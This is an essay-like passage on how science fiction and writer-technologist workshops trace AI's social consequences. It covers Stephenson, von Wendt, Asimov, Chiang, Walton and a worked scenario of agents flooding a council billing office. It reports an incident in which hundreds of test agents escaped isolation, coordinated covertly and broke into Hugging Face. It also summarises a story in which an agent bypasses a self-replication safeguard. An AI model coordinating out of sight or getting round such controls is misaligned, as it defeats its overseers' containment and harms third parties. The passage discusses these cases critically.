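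Stephenson thinks a few AIs may be as dangerous as bears or hornets. He takes comfort in how competition in nature prevents any one species from dominating completely, since even *Tyrannosaurus rex* could be gored by a *Triceratops*. He would therefore train AIs to fight other AIs. If he had the time and the knowledge, he says, he would build AIs that prey on existing models by feeding them false data, cutting off their power and discouraging their investors.

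The argument depends on two premises: that rival AIs will hold one another back, and that people will do well out of the resulting balance. The second is doubtful even in nature, where an ecosystem can be healthy while many of its species die out. Humans became safe among the animals largely by being cleverer than all of them. In the discussion after his talk, Stephenson half concedes this with the example of mites that live at the base of human eyelashes and eat dead skin. Neither the mites nor most of their hosts know that the other exists. He suggests that people might one day thrive in the same way on what far more powerful AIs throw away, an outcome many readers would not count as a success.

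His fellow novelists have imagined the balance going wrong. In Stross's *Accelerando*, as one of Alexander's readers recalls, the descendants of automated trading systems drive humanity out of the inner solar system by being too good at economics, without needing to conquer anyone. The LessWrong essay *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* uses the novel to think about a world of many AIs, and its author doubts that a balance of power would preserve anything like a normal economy. The plot doesn't prove this would happen, but it does explain how competition among machines could ruin people even if no machine set out to harm them.

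There is now some evidence on the first premise. In July 2026, during a test of their abilities, a large number of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 of them found a way to communicate and worked together towards goals that none could have reached alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board.

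This weakens the case for Stephenson's plan but doesn't refute it. The agents came from one company and had no reason to be enemies, so a fair test would use AIs from different makers with opposed goals. But using machines to guard against other machines only works if they don't join forces, and nobody can now assume that AIs will stay apart just because their makers intended it. Stephenson's predator AIs would also be dangerous themselves, since an AI trained to cut off another machine's power could cut off a hospital's power just as well.

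One reader of the talk, who works on AI in Silicon Valley, objected that today's models are lifeless collections of numbers and that it is unclear how they would come to respond to the competitive pressures that shape animals. The reader was more afraid of people who use AI to get ahead of everyone else than of AI itself.

Stephenson says his main worry at present is mental dependence. He quotes the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who held that every augmentation is also an amputation. Teachers tell one another that their students use ChatGPT for everything and so learn nothing. Stephenson fears a generation like the Eloi in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, feeble people who rely on machines they could never rebuild. He proposes supervised, handwritten exams, which schools could introduce immediately.

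This objection combines a factual claim with a judgment about what to prioritize. The factual claim rests on what teachers say, and Stephenson cites no study that measures how much students have lost. Handwritten exams can't make students learn, but they would help provide that evidence by showing what students can do unaided. One advantage of prioritizing this problem is that the harm is visible now and the remedy is cheap.

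It also fits with the researchers' concerns. METR's tests suggest that people are still better than AI at work that needs judgement. People acquire that judgement through years of doing difficult work themselves. If students stop doing that work, fewer people will be able to notice when an AI's plausible answer is wrong. A society that relied on AI in this way would find it much harder to catch a misaligned system.

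### A novelist who came to share the fear

Some novelists, such as Vinge and James K. Decker, have never needed persuading that AI could cause a catastrophe. Karl von Wendt is a more revealing case because he wrote about the danger before he came to believe in it.

Von Wendt has published more than 50 books in German under the name Karl Olsberg. The first, *Das System* (2007), a thriller about an AI that gets out of control, became a national bestseller. In *VIRTUA*, a January 2023 post announcing a new novel of that name, he admits that he had no idea how an AI could really escape control when he wrote *Das System*, which he regards as highly speculative science fiction. Since then, he says, reality has come "uncomfortably close" to his plots. In 2022 he took part in the AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to work on the problem, and came away expecting human-level AI much sooner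 than before.

He calls *Virtua* probably his most realistic novel about AI. Its hero, a psychologist named Daniel, takes a job in Berlin with a company racing to build the first AI with general abilities. The company seems to be winning with an AI called Virtua, but some of the staff doubt whether management should trust it. Then a hacking attack appears to destroy years of research, and the head of the safety team disappears. One reader especially liked how the race leads the head of the project to cut back on safety, step by step.

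Von Wendt says the novel is a warning of what might happen, not a prediction. In the discussion below the post, he says he is deeply sceptical that anyone can make an uncontrollable AI provably beneficial, even in theory, though he stops short of calling it impossible. He thinks it would be much easier to avoid a catastrophe by not building such an AI than by solving alignment in time. He also thinks developers should have to show that their systems are safe before they build them.

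His change of mind is only modest evidence that the danger is real. He says he isn't much of an expert, and he has sold many books about AI getting out of control. He also learned most of what changed his expectations from people who were already worried, so his agreement with them is not an independent opinion.

In the discussion, two readers asked how Virtua could talk to a character outside the company before its launch. Von Wendt replied that he hadn't thought it through, but had since come up with an explanation for the revised edition. A novelist can repair a plot hole like this afterwards, so the fact that a story hangs together is little evidence that it could happen. On the other hand, *Virtua* depicts an AI that emotionally manipulates a man, and at about the time von Wendt announced the book, a LessWrong user described a similar experience with a real chatbot.

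*Virtua* also combines two dangers that Chiang's essay treats as alternatives. Its company cuts corners for fear of losing a race, the behaviour Chiang and Stross complain about, and builds a machine it may not be able to control. Von Wendt differs most from the sceptical novelists over what to do. Doctorow sees no need for a moratorium and would rather burst the bubble and prosecute people who misuse AI. Von Wendt wants companies to hold off building an AI they can't control until someone has proved it will be safe. Which policy is better depends heavily on whether AI can keep speeding up its own development. The novelists who dismissed that possibility in 2017 and 2021 were judging machines much weaker than today's.

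## How fiction traces the consequences of a technology

The main argument for taking fiction seriously as a guide to technology is that novelists can be good at working out how a new machine will affect the people around it, even if they are wrong about catastrophe. Predicting an invention is fairly easy, and engineers usually do it better. It is much harder to trace how millions of people will adapt to the invention and then to one another's adaptations, until they arrive at an outcome nobody chose.

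### Who predicted the traffic jam

The usual slogan for this argument is that a good science fiction story should predict the traffic jam and not the car. Most people credit it to Frederik Pohl, a novelist and editor of the magazine *Galaxy*. Rupert (2017), for example, used the line and Pohl's name as the title of a blog post arguing that technologists should also foresee the problems they create. *Concept 2*, a page about research at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, credits Isaac Asimov instead. But *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025), a paper partly from the same institute, cites a 1968 editorial by Pohl, who introduced the line with "Somebody once said" and did not claim it as his own.

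That somebody was probably Asimov. Garson O'Toole, who investigates the origins of quotations, collected several early versions in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* (2025). He reports that Asimov wrote in 1953 that it was easy to predict a car in 1880 but "very hard to predict a traffic problem". The same year, Asimov divided science fiction plots into three kinds, as All The Tropes explains in *Asimov's Three Kinds of Science Fiction*. Gadget stories are about how an invention works, adventure stories use it as a prop, and social stories are about how it changes daily life.

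Asimov returned to the subject in a 1965 essay, "Future? Tense!", which a forum post called *Asimov on Science Fiction* summarises. He made up stories that a writer in 1880 might have told about the car. One is full of nonsensical machinery. In another, the car thunders to a girl's rescue like a horse, with foam around its air intake, and then drinks from a can of petrol. The last is a satire called "Crunch!", about a man who spends all day looking for somewhere to park. Asimov thought that H. G. Wells, writing in 1901, had foreseen several effects of mass car ownership but missed the parking problem. He thought a story like "Crunch!" might have alerted at least some policymakers to it. He concluded that what matters is "not the action, in short, but the reaction".

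Asimov was writing with hindsight, since car parks already existed. He and the other writers in O'Toole's collection were mostly describing their profession's failure to predict the social consequences of technology. Heinlein wrote in 1966 that he knew of no author who had foreseen how cars would change courtship. In 1972 the editor Gardner Dozois wrote that most science fiction can predict the car and some can predict the drive-in cinema, but that stories that can predict what the drive-in would do to teenagers' sexual behaviour are "vanishingly rare". By 2014 Cory Doctorow was recalling this remark about the difficulty of the task as a description of a science fiction writer's job. Karnofsky's scoring of Asimov's predictions supports the original remark, since Asimov was much better at predicting what technology could do than how economies and cultures would respond.

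Pohl made a more modest claim late in life. In an interview quoted in University of Illinois Press' *Five quotes from Frederik Pohl*, he said that science fiction is very good at showing what is likely "given this assumption or that assumption", and that nobody pays attention to its warnings. Stanley Schmidt, who edited the magazine *Analog* for many years, similarly calls stories "trial runs" in SFWA's *One Crystal Ball, Slightly Used*. Such stories explore what would follow from an assumption without forecasting that it will come true, so they haven't failed if it turns out to be false. If it does come true, readers already have a list of consequences to look out for, just as a reader of "Crunch!" in 1880 would have known to ask where all the cars would go.

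### From one premise to a collision

The first-order effects of a technology are what people do with it directly, such as driving to places they used to walk to. Second-order effects come from people and institutions adapting to it. Once driving is cheap, for instance, many families move to the suburbs. Third-order effects come from adapting to those adaptations, as when a city knocks down buildings to make room for commuters' cars. A writer can follow this chain in five steps.

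1. Fix one premise. Change one thing about the world and leave the rest alone. With three new inventions in the story, nobody can tell which of them caused what.
2. List who must adapt, including people who will never use the technology.
3. Follow the effects in order. Work out the sensible response for each person or institution, then how everyone else would respond to that.
4. Find where two adaptations collide, so that each makes the other worse.
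5. Tell the story from the position of someone who bears the cost.

Suppose that personal AI agents dispute every bill their owners receive. The people who must adapt include the owners, people without agents, the staff of a council's billing office and the councillors who set its budget. The direct effect is good for the owners, because their agents catch mistakes the owners would have missed. But agents can write letters effortlessly, so they dispute the correct bills as well.

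The council's billing office can answer 200 letters a day. It used to receive 150, and now it receives 900. The backlog grows by 700 a day and reaches 175,000 after a year of 250 working days. Someone whose letter arrives then will wait 875 working days for a reply. The council therefore installs software that refuses every complaint automatically, and its staff deal only with appeals.

These adaptations interfere with one another. Suppose 800 of the 900 letters come from agents and 100 from people who write for themselves. Only one in ten of the agents' complaints is justified, but six in ten of the others are, because people rarely write unless something is wrong. The agents appeal against every refusal, while only one in five of the people without agents does, because the rest assume that somebody at the council has looked into their complaint. The staff answer appeals in the order they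 arrive.

| For each day's letters | From agents | From people without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 800 | 100 |
| Justified complaints | 80 | 60 |
| Appeals after the automatic refusal | 800 | 20 |
| Appeals answered within the year | 195 | 5 |
| Chance of getting a wrong bill corrected within the year | 24% | 5% |

The software has barely helped the council, which now receives 820 appeals a day and still falls behind by 620. The 80 letters it has prevented would all have come from people without agents. These people lose most, because their chance of getting a wrong bill corrected is now about a fifth of everyone else's.

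Working out the numbers also reveals a better policy. Only 140 of the 900 daily complaints are justified, and the staff could deal with those 140 if they knew which ones they were. The council should have bought software that sorts the letters instead of software that refuses them.

As with a traffic jam, nothing seems wrong until the office reaches its limit. The staff can keep up with 190 letters a day, but at 210 they fall further behind every day. Anyone who looked only at the first few months of agents, when the number of letters was rising from 150 to 200 a day, would have concluded that the office was coping.

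In a third round of effects, the council might charge £5 for an appeal, which would deter poor people more than rich ones. Or a charity might lend agents to people who have none, which would be fairer but would increase the number of appeals. These are possibilities to check, and the story is not evidence that any particular council would charge for appeals.

### What a novelist can add

A forecaster might give a 60% chance that half of all councils will refuse complaints automatically by 2030. Someone could later confirm that this happened without learning whom it harmed, while a novelist would start with one of the people harmed.

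A novelist might write about Maureen, whose council tax bill should have fallen when her husband died and left her living alone. It didn't, and her son offers to lend her his AI agent. But the agent would have to read her bank statements, and she doesn't want him to find out how much she gives his sister. She has paid every bill on the day it arrived for forty years, so she pays this one too and then writes to complain. Since she owes nothing, no one at the council has any reason to look at her account.

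A clerk in the billing office suspects that many of the refusals are wrong. But the monthly report counts a refusal as an answer, and the office has met its target for the first time in years. The councillors see the figures, congratulate the manager and cut two posts.

Some of these details affect the outcome, but the table includes none of them. For example, if a refusal counts as an answer, the people who could fix the problem will see a success. A forecaster could add that to a model but would have to think of it first, and imagining an ordinary week in the office is a good way to think of it.

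The same details make the story more persuasive than it deserves to be, as the conjunction fallacy would suggest. Readers who have read about Maureen will find the council's behaviour more likely than readers who have seen only the table, even though her bank statements aren't evidence of how councils behave. Doing the arithmetic before writing the scenes helps guard against this.

### Chiang's virtual pets

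Ted Chiang, who doubted in his essays that a computer could make itself smarter, wrote one of the most careful stories of this kind, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010). It is about "digients", digital creatures that live in a virtual world called Data Earth. They begin knowing almost nothing and learn only from experience, so someone has to raise them. A start-up called Blue Gamma sells them as talking pets and leaves most of the teaching to its customers.

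Blue Gamma hires Ana, whose zoo has closed, to train the first digients. She flags any that seem resentful, and the company excludes their digital genomes from the next generation because it wants a personality that "won't frustrate customers". Days before the launch, a digient named Lolly bumps into a toy bridge and swears. One of the founders worries that the others have heard the word too, and orders the staff to restore every digient to its state from three days earlier, which erases experiences including the first time they rolled down a hill. Nobody in the scene is cruel, and the founder's decision makes commercial sense.

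The company gambles on charging customers whenever they make food for their digients, so its income depends on people staying entertained. At first they do. A hundred thousand customers buy digients in the first year, and playgrounds and daycare centres open across Data Earth. Owners in different time zones share a digient so that it can stay awake nearly all day and grow up faster. In a passage that Boing Boing (2010) reprinted, one owner praises her digient, Natasha, for hugging another that has fallen over. Natasha then pushes one over. The owner meant to reward kindness but gave Natasha a reason to want other digients to get hurt. Alignment researchers worry about the same mistake in much more powerful systems.

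The novelty then wears off. A LessWrong post recommending *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* describes how Blue Gamma fails and life gets harder for the owners who refuse to suspend their digients. The review in Strange Horizons notes that the story covers about a decade and follows the few people who keep raising their digients. Ana once earned a salary for this work, but the remaining owners do it without pay.

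Data Earth, the virtual world where the digients live, becomes obsolete. According to the Kara.Reviews review of *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, moving the digients to its successor would mean rewriting the engine they run on, which costs more than their owners can afford. The digients end up in a private copy of Data Earth that only their owners visit. Their isolation, like a traffic jam, results from choices that are each reasonable. Users move to a better virtual world, and owners keep caring for creatures they love.

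The need for money leads to the worst choice in the book. A company called Binary Desire offers to pay for digients who will do sex work, and the money would keep their engine running. Sloppy Seconds Gallery's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2026) recounts that Derek, who designed the digients' bodies, lets his digient Marco decide for himself. Marco agrees, but Ana refuses on behalf of hers. The blog argues that only this offer makes the digients' survival economically possible. Fantasy Literature's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects by Ted Chiang* asks whether programming the digients to enjoy the work would excuse it.

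The novella has not predicted well how engineers would build AI. Today's chatbots learned to talk from enormous quantities of text rather than by being raised from infancy. But the economic part of the story doesn't depend on how the digients learn. An AI companion that runs on a company's computers will last only as long as someone pays for them, however attached its user has become. Chiang shows what could happen to people who have befriended an AI when the company closes. *AI 2027* mentions such people only in passing.

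### Walton's case against the genre

Jo Lindsay Walton, a researcher at the University of Sussex who also writes science fiction, would object to the question of what the digients feel. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Walton asks readers to imagine that killers commit massacres near their homes every day, while a popular kind of story invites sympathy for the killers' weapons. The storytellers say these stories are mostly for fun but also raise serious questions, such as what would happen if "we" lost control of the weapons. Walton thinks fiction about AI is often like this. The AI industry already does harm through warfare, inequality and its demand for energy and minerals, but most writers would rather discuss whether robots have feelings.

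Walton's second complaint is that the stories misrepresent the technology. Machine learning, the statistical method behind nearly all current AI, has been slow to appear in fiction, and writers who do use it often get it wrong. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, a scientist wants to open the "black box" of the robot Klara's mind. Real machine learning models are hard to understand because they have picked up patterns too complex to put into rules. But Klara, who narrates the novel, can explain herself, and is mysterious only in the way that people are.

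Walton's best example is Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL", in which a language model holds the complete text of everything it has read. Real models generally don't, though they can sometimes repeat passages. A novelist is free to invent a machine that does, but many people wrongly believe that real models work this way, so the story confirms their mistake instead of making them look again at their own world.

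Walton compares the genre to a charming, semi-retired expert who hasn't kept up with the field and corrects the people who have. He thinks some stories succeed in spite of the genre, such as Stephen Oram's "Poisoning Prejudice", whose protagonist keeps uploading pictures of petty crime so that the police will devote more resources to the area. Kornbluth (1959) had already argued in *The Failure of the Science Fiction Novel as Social Criticism* that such novels had little force as social criticism, although he had written a famous satire of advertising with Pohl.

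Walton has identified a real weakness, and the Hewitt example suggests that writers can check for it before publishing by asking someone who knows the technology whether the plot relies on a popular error. But most of the criticism is about stories centred on a humanlike machine. The council's agents have no inner lives, and the plot would work just as well with simpler machines, as long as they were fast. Oram's story, in which a resident adapts to an automated system, is similar. Such stories don't have to go against the genre, since Asimov was recommending something like them in 1953.

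"Especially bad" also implies a comparison, but Walton discusses a selection of stories without comparing them with anything else. Newspapers and company announcements misdescribe machine learning too, and nobody can tell whether fiction is worse without examining them in a similar way.

The old themes have also become more relevant since Walton's article appeared in January 2024. One of the genre's twentieth-century preoccupations it lists is whether machines will depart from their rules or apply them too literally. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, so engineers now have to ask that question in their work. Walton expected conditions to change, perhaps before the article came out.

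Two of the objections still hold despite this answer. Some harms are hard to show through one person like Maureen. The carbon emissions from a data centre, for example, affect billions of people slightly, over decades. Walton also argues, in a reading of Annalee Newitz's "The Blue Fairy's Manifesto", that an invented world can make weak political ideas look more coherent than they are. Similarly, a writer could make the council's software look harmful just by choosing the right numbers.

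### Experiments on imagined technologies

Researchers can check the numbers by trying out parts of the story on real people, a method Rahwan and colleagues call "science fiction science". They imitate a technology that does not exist yet, place volunteers in the imagined situation, change one feature at a time and measure what the volunteers think and do. They aim to get round the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to change while it is new, before people know what it will do. By the time they know, so many habits and institutions depend on it that it is hard to change.

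The imitation can be as simple as a written description, or use pictures, virtual reality or actors. In one study, volunteers took orders from a robot boss that blinked and moved its neck by itself, while experimenters watched through cameras and secretly made its decisions. In the most elaborate versions, researchers have shut people in purpose-built habitats to find out how a crew might cope on Mars.

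In the best-known example, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon began asking people in 2016 what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid hitting someone. As citizens, people wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted a car that would put its passengers first. Novelists look for this kind of conflict, and here the same people were often on both sides. A later version, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. The researchers say this work has informed policy and legislation, but they admit that the influence of such studies is hard to measure.

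Other experiments are closer to the council's problem. In repeated games where two players do best by trusting each other, people cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with other people, because they considered it acceptable to exploit a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that tax fraud is likely to increase once people can delegate tasks to AI agents. Both results suggest some owners would let their agents send the council complaints they would be ashamed to write themselves.

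Rahwan and colleagues discuss three ways in which such experiments can mislead. Volunteers may not behave as future users will, and some may fill gaps in a description with science fiction they know, which can bias the results. The real technology may also differ from the one described. About 20 years ago, surveys asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to enhance their minds, but the field developed in other directions. Society may also change in the meantime, as when the Covid-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

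For these reasons, they recommend studying technologies that already exist, at least as small prototypes, and whose effects would be moderate and appear quickly enough to measure. Their example of what to avoid is Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which supersonic flying cars lead to the collapse of nation states. For AI, they suggest narrow uses such as medical triage. These limits are sensible, but they exclude most of what this kind of fiction is good for. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce a backlog that takes a year to build, and no experiment can test the ending of *AI 2027*.

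The Naked Capitalism blog post *Science Fiction Science and Artificial Intelligence in Our Future* makes the more basic objection that researchers generally don't know in advance which questions to ask. In the 1980s its author worked near a laboratory that was developing genetically modified crops. The scientists there never considered that much of the public might dislike the idea. Rahwan and colleagues cite such crops as a technology that might have benefited from early experiments, but the scientists best placed to suggest an experiment saw nothing to investigate.

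The objection is correct, and a good reason to use fiction and experiments together. Writing a story takes few resources, so a hundred writers can produce a hundred possible collisions, most of them wrong, and researchers can test the few that look plausible and serious. In *Science Fiction Science*, Rahwan presents the method as a complement to science fiction and expert panels, and is working on guidelines for choosing suitable questions.

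The number to test in the council's case is the share of people who appeal after an automatic refusal. A researcher could give 400 volunteers a wrong bill, refuse their complaints and count the appeals. If three in five appealed instead of one in five, people without agents would have a 14% chance of a correction within the year, compared with 23% for people with agents, and much of the injustice in the story would disappear. The experiment would not show whether a real council would install the software or whether its councillors would cut the two posts.

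## How writers and technologists work together

A novelist who sets a story in a council's billing office may not know what the software there can do, and an engineer who does may never have thought about the clerk who works there. To address this, universities, charities, an army and a chip maker have tried having writers and technologists write together. The results depended heavily on what the organisers had decided before the writing began.

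### Who asks the question

Five writers and filmmakers met six AI researchers at Stanford University for a day and a half in the summer of 2024, and the researchers chose the subjects. The researchers gave talks in the morning and worked in pairs with the writers in the afternoon. Each pair spent ten minutes on one of the researcher's own papers, ten listing its first- and second-order effects, ten building a world around one effect, ten inventing a character whom that world unsettles, and 40 writing a three-page scene. Levent's *Stories for the Future* includes the full timetable so that others can copy it.

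John Thickstun brought a paper on watermarks, hidden signals in a model's text that let people show later that a machine wrote it. He and the filmmaker Sophie Barthes turned it into "SAM", set in 2124, when everyone writes with the help of AI that watermarks its text. An analyst at a company called ClosedAI finds a document with no watermark, because its author practises "the ancient art of unassisted writing". In an afternoon, the pair had found a second-order consequence of watermarking, which is that a tool developed to identify machine-written text also identifies human writers once nearly all text is watermarked.

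Starting from a paper gives the writer something specific and true. The drawback is that the questions come only from what the researchers already study. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center avoided this in June 2026 by starting from fantasy novels. Berkman Klein Center's *AI is ‘Magic’* describes a workshop in four stages:

1. Each group studied the magic in one book: who can use it, who governs it, what it costs, what it corrupts and where its limits are.
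2. They wrote the people, institutions, creatures and rules on sticky notes and drew lines between them to show how power or energy flowed.
3. They replaced the magic with AI and let the world change to suit it.
4. Each participant wrote a 200-word story about one thread of the new world.

In Brandon Sanderson's *Mistborn*, for example, the nobility controls the metals that fuel magic. A group that swaps the magic for AI has an obvious reason to ask who controls the chips and the electricity. The center reports that the stories dealt more with governance, sacrifice, inheritance and the power of ordinary people than with the accuracy or bias of AI. People who know little about AI can take part on equal terms. But Yudkowsky's warning about fictional evidence applies here. Sanderson made the metals scarce for his plot, so the group would need someone who knows the industry to judge whether computing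 power will stay scarce.

Sometimes the client chooses the question that writers explore. In 2019 France's Ministry of Armed Forces set up Red Team Défense, a group of science fiction authors, scriptwriters and illustrators, to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. Université PSL's *A Final Season for Red Team Defense* describes the last two scenarios, which the team presented in June 2023. In "The Space Rush", competition for the resources of the Moon and the asteroids leads to sabotage and then open conflict. In "Facing the Hydra", an implant gives anyone new skills instantly, so French soldiers abroad face an enemy that can turn any willing civilian into a fighter. Both scenarios are inventive, but the ministry's request limited the writers to threats.

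Intel's chips take years to design, and around 2010 its futurist, Brian David Johnson, wanted engineers to think about how people would live with chips that did not exist yet. In his method, science fiction prototyping, the writer picks a technology, builds a world around it, follows its effects on people to the point where they have to change, and then asks what the story taught. *Baymax or HAL 9000?*, a 2025 conference paper, recommends the same approach for discussing the good and bad effects of a fully digital future.

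### Who holds the pen

The Stanford organisers asked the screenwriters to do the writing. In Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Ethics of AI through Narrative* (2025), an interview with Thickstun and Barthes, Thickstun says the exercise gave him sympathy for screenwriters who get technology wrong, because drama so easily takes precedence over accuracy. Barthes worried that accurate information would turn the scene into a lecture. If collaborators with these different concerns disagree over a line, the one writing the script has the advantage.

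SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026) describes "Contested Futures", a workshop held in Berlin one Friday in May 2026. SCRIPTS, a research cluster, organised it with a science fiction bookshop. Seventeen people took part, among them a company's head of AI, a doctoral researcher and a retired IT specialist. Three groups imagined Berlin in 2036, one as a dystopia, one as a utopia and one as something in between. Each group had a coach, who later wrote a text based on the session.

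The stories differ from what the groups had invented. The dystopia group's scenario ended with a crowd watching the Olympic opening ceremony on giant screens because Berlin had once again failed to win the Games. Hannig (2026) shares the credit for *Dystopian Scenario* with "the Dystopia Team", but SCRIPTS's *Contested Futures* (2026) summarises it as a story in which Berlin is going to host the Games and can't afford the construction. The group in between had imagined one school with a public AI and another where wealthier parents pay for a better one. The journalist and novelist Jens Lubbadeh turned this into *AI Futures in Tension* (SCRIPTS, 2026), a story about two teenagers that opens after a football team from Marzahn has beaten one from Zehlendorf 5–1. The changes may well be improvements, but the account of the workshop is a better source than the stories for what the participants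 thought about AI.

*AI 2041* (2021) clearly separates the technologist's work from the novelist's. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google in China, mapped out when he expected various AI technologies to mature. The novelist Chen Qiufan wrote ten stories based on the map, and Lee followed each with an essay on the technology. In "The Golden Elephant", a family in Mumbai lets an insurer's AI advise them in return for lower premiums. Nobody told the AI about caste, but it has learned from the data that a match across caste lines raises the family's risk, so it discourages the daughter from seeing a boy. Readers can judge Lee's essay and Chen's story separately, which they can't do with *AI 2027* because it doesn't show where the forecasters' work ends and Alexander's begins.

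Future Tense Fiction, a series from Arizona State University, also keeps writers and experts apart. A writer publishes a story and an expert responds to it. One response, *The AI House of Mirrors* (2025) in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions that a child's school insists on using questionable software that claims to detect worrying behaviour. This arrangement protects the writer's independence, but the expert responds too late to fix a mistake in the plot. The university's earlier anthology, *Hieroglyph* (2014), involved experts earlier in the process. For his contribution, Neal Stephenson worked with a structural engineer on whether anyone could build a steel tower 20 kilometres high.

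Researchers can also write scenarios without a novelist. At AI Impacts, Kokotajlo wrote timelines while others described a day in someone's life. The group ran a larger event over two days in June 2021, and its announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), said that the writing needed no literary merit and that people could come just to criticise. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) sets out the method: write a draft, ask others how realistic it is, revise it, and repeat until the objections die down. One sample objection, "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?", is a good question for most AI scenarios and takes no knowledge of AI to ask.

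Karl von Wendt, the novelist who came to share the researchers' fears, worked on a story with colleagues at the AI Safety Camp in 2023. *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), credited to six people, is about amateur programmers who release an AI agent that can improve itself. The programmers include a routine to stop it running copies of itself, but the agent treats the resulting error message as a bug and finds a way round it. Before long, rival copies are fighting over the internet. The story has hardly any named characters and reads more like a report than a novel, but it is precise about what goes wrong and in what order.

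### What the rules forbid

The Stanford organisers banned scenes about whether an AI is a person or about AI as a threat, because they thought the best-known films had overused both plots. The pairs found other sources of conflict. In "Maintainers of Emptiness", machines have replaced politicians and large group relationships have replaced families. The narrator secretly dreams of living with just one man, and the walls of their home sense this and turn a chilly blue. Another scene follows a virtual-reality sculptor who leaves her flat for the first time when someone steals her work.

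Levent admits that AI causes the tension in all these worlds, even though it is never explicitly the villain. A story needs conflict, and if AI is the only new thing in it, the conflict will probably come from AI. Levent suggests that writers look for conflict elsewhere, in romance, adventure or a mystery.

The ban also made some participants uneasy. Thickstun arrived wanting more hopeful stories about technology, but someone told him that writing only hopeful ones would feel like being a shill for the companies that build it. He said the remark "stopped me dead in my tracks". Barthes thought truthful stories were more important than hopeful ones. Another drawback was that the ban excluded the outcome that researchers such as Hubinger most fear. A workshop can reasonably leave that outcome out, but its stories are then not evidence that the danger is small.

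The organisers in Berlin asked for plausible, concrete scenarios with "no miracles, no aliens", and assigned each group a tone in advance. Hermann (2026), in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias*, describes coaching the utopian group, which had about an hour to build its scenario. The group planned a day in the life of a teenager called Kai, with AI working mostly in the background. But they first had to imagine monopolies broken up, the technology companies' profits shared out and a basic income introduced. The dystopian group could simply imagine existing problems getting worse. If utopias take more invention than dystopias, the number of bleak stories about AI partly reflects how hard each kind is to write, as well as what writers expect.

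The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, set the most demanding rules. Its *Worldbuilding competition* attracted 144 teams in 2022, with a prize fund of up to $100,000. Every entry had to be set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. The imagined world had to have avoided major wars and catastrophe, and the future had to look bright. Teams submitted two events and a statistic for each year from 2022, two stories about a day in someone's life, answers to a list of questions, and a piece of art, music or video.

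The contest had asked for a plausible and hopeful world with early AGI. One of the third-placed entries, "Hall of Mirrors", met these conditions by keeping the world's only AGI in strict quarantine, where it composes music and writes a few books on carefully chosen topics, while more limited AI transforms everyday life. On *Imagine*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the winning entries, team leader Michael Vassar said he expected AGI to arrive much more slowly. He called it "extremely contrived" for people to develop it as fast as in his story and handle it well enough to have a real chance of surviving. The entry doesn't mention his doubt that a world with early AGI could be both plausible and hopeful.

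Other organisers restrict a story's technology but not its ending. Stephenson's slogan for *Hieroglyph*, "no hackers, no hyperspace, no holocaust", restricts both. P. W. Singer and August Cole, who write what they call fictional intelligence for military readers, use only technology that already exists or is in development. Their novels *Ghost Fleet* (2015) and *Burn-In* (2020) include hundreds of endnotes as evidence. A rule like theirs is easier to defend because readers can check whether the author followed it. But it will miss real surprises. A writer who followed it in 2016 would have struggled to justify a chatbot as capable as those of 2026.

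### Who pays and who owns the stories

The Future of Life Institute has used stories both to explore its cause and to advertise it. Its 2022 worldbuilding contest let entrants invent any hopeful world that fitted the premise. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that academics from two Cambridge research centres won second prize. The institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) offered $70,000 for creative work that taught people about the risks of superintelligence, and received more than 180 entries.

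By 2025 the institute was asking for work in support of one particular essay, "Keep The Future Human", by Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders. Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* offered more than $100,000 for work that explored the essay's key messages. Aguirre and colleagues judged entries partly on whether they would help the essay's ideas reach more people. Anyone who recruited another entrant received a $30 voucher. One suggested entry was a 3,000-word story in which someone in 2050 looks back on how humanity came to flourish. The contest page states all this, so entrants weren't deceived, but a reader who finds such a story elsewhere needs to know that its author had a financial reason to agree with Aguirre.

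The Future of Life Institute has also published stories with both good and bad outcomes. Its *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists *Tomorrow's AI*, a website with 13 scenarios in which AI changes the world "for better or worse".

Sponsors can have an interest even if they ask for nothing. Google lent a group of writers its AI writing tool, Wordcraft. *Wordcraft Writers Workshop* (Sloan, Hamilton and colleagues) collects 13 of their pieces, with a note that nobody gave the writers explicit guidance or instruction. Google did not need to, because every piece advertised the tool. Lee wrote the essays in *AI 2041*, and his firm invests in AI companies, so he profits if people welcome the technology. The vignettes workshop had support from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which already believed that advanced AI could be dangerous. These interests don't make the stories wrong, but readers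 should be able to see them disclosed on the first page.

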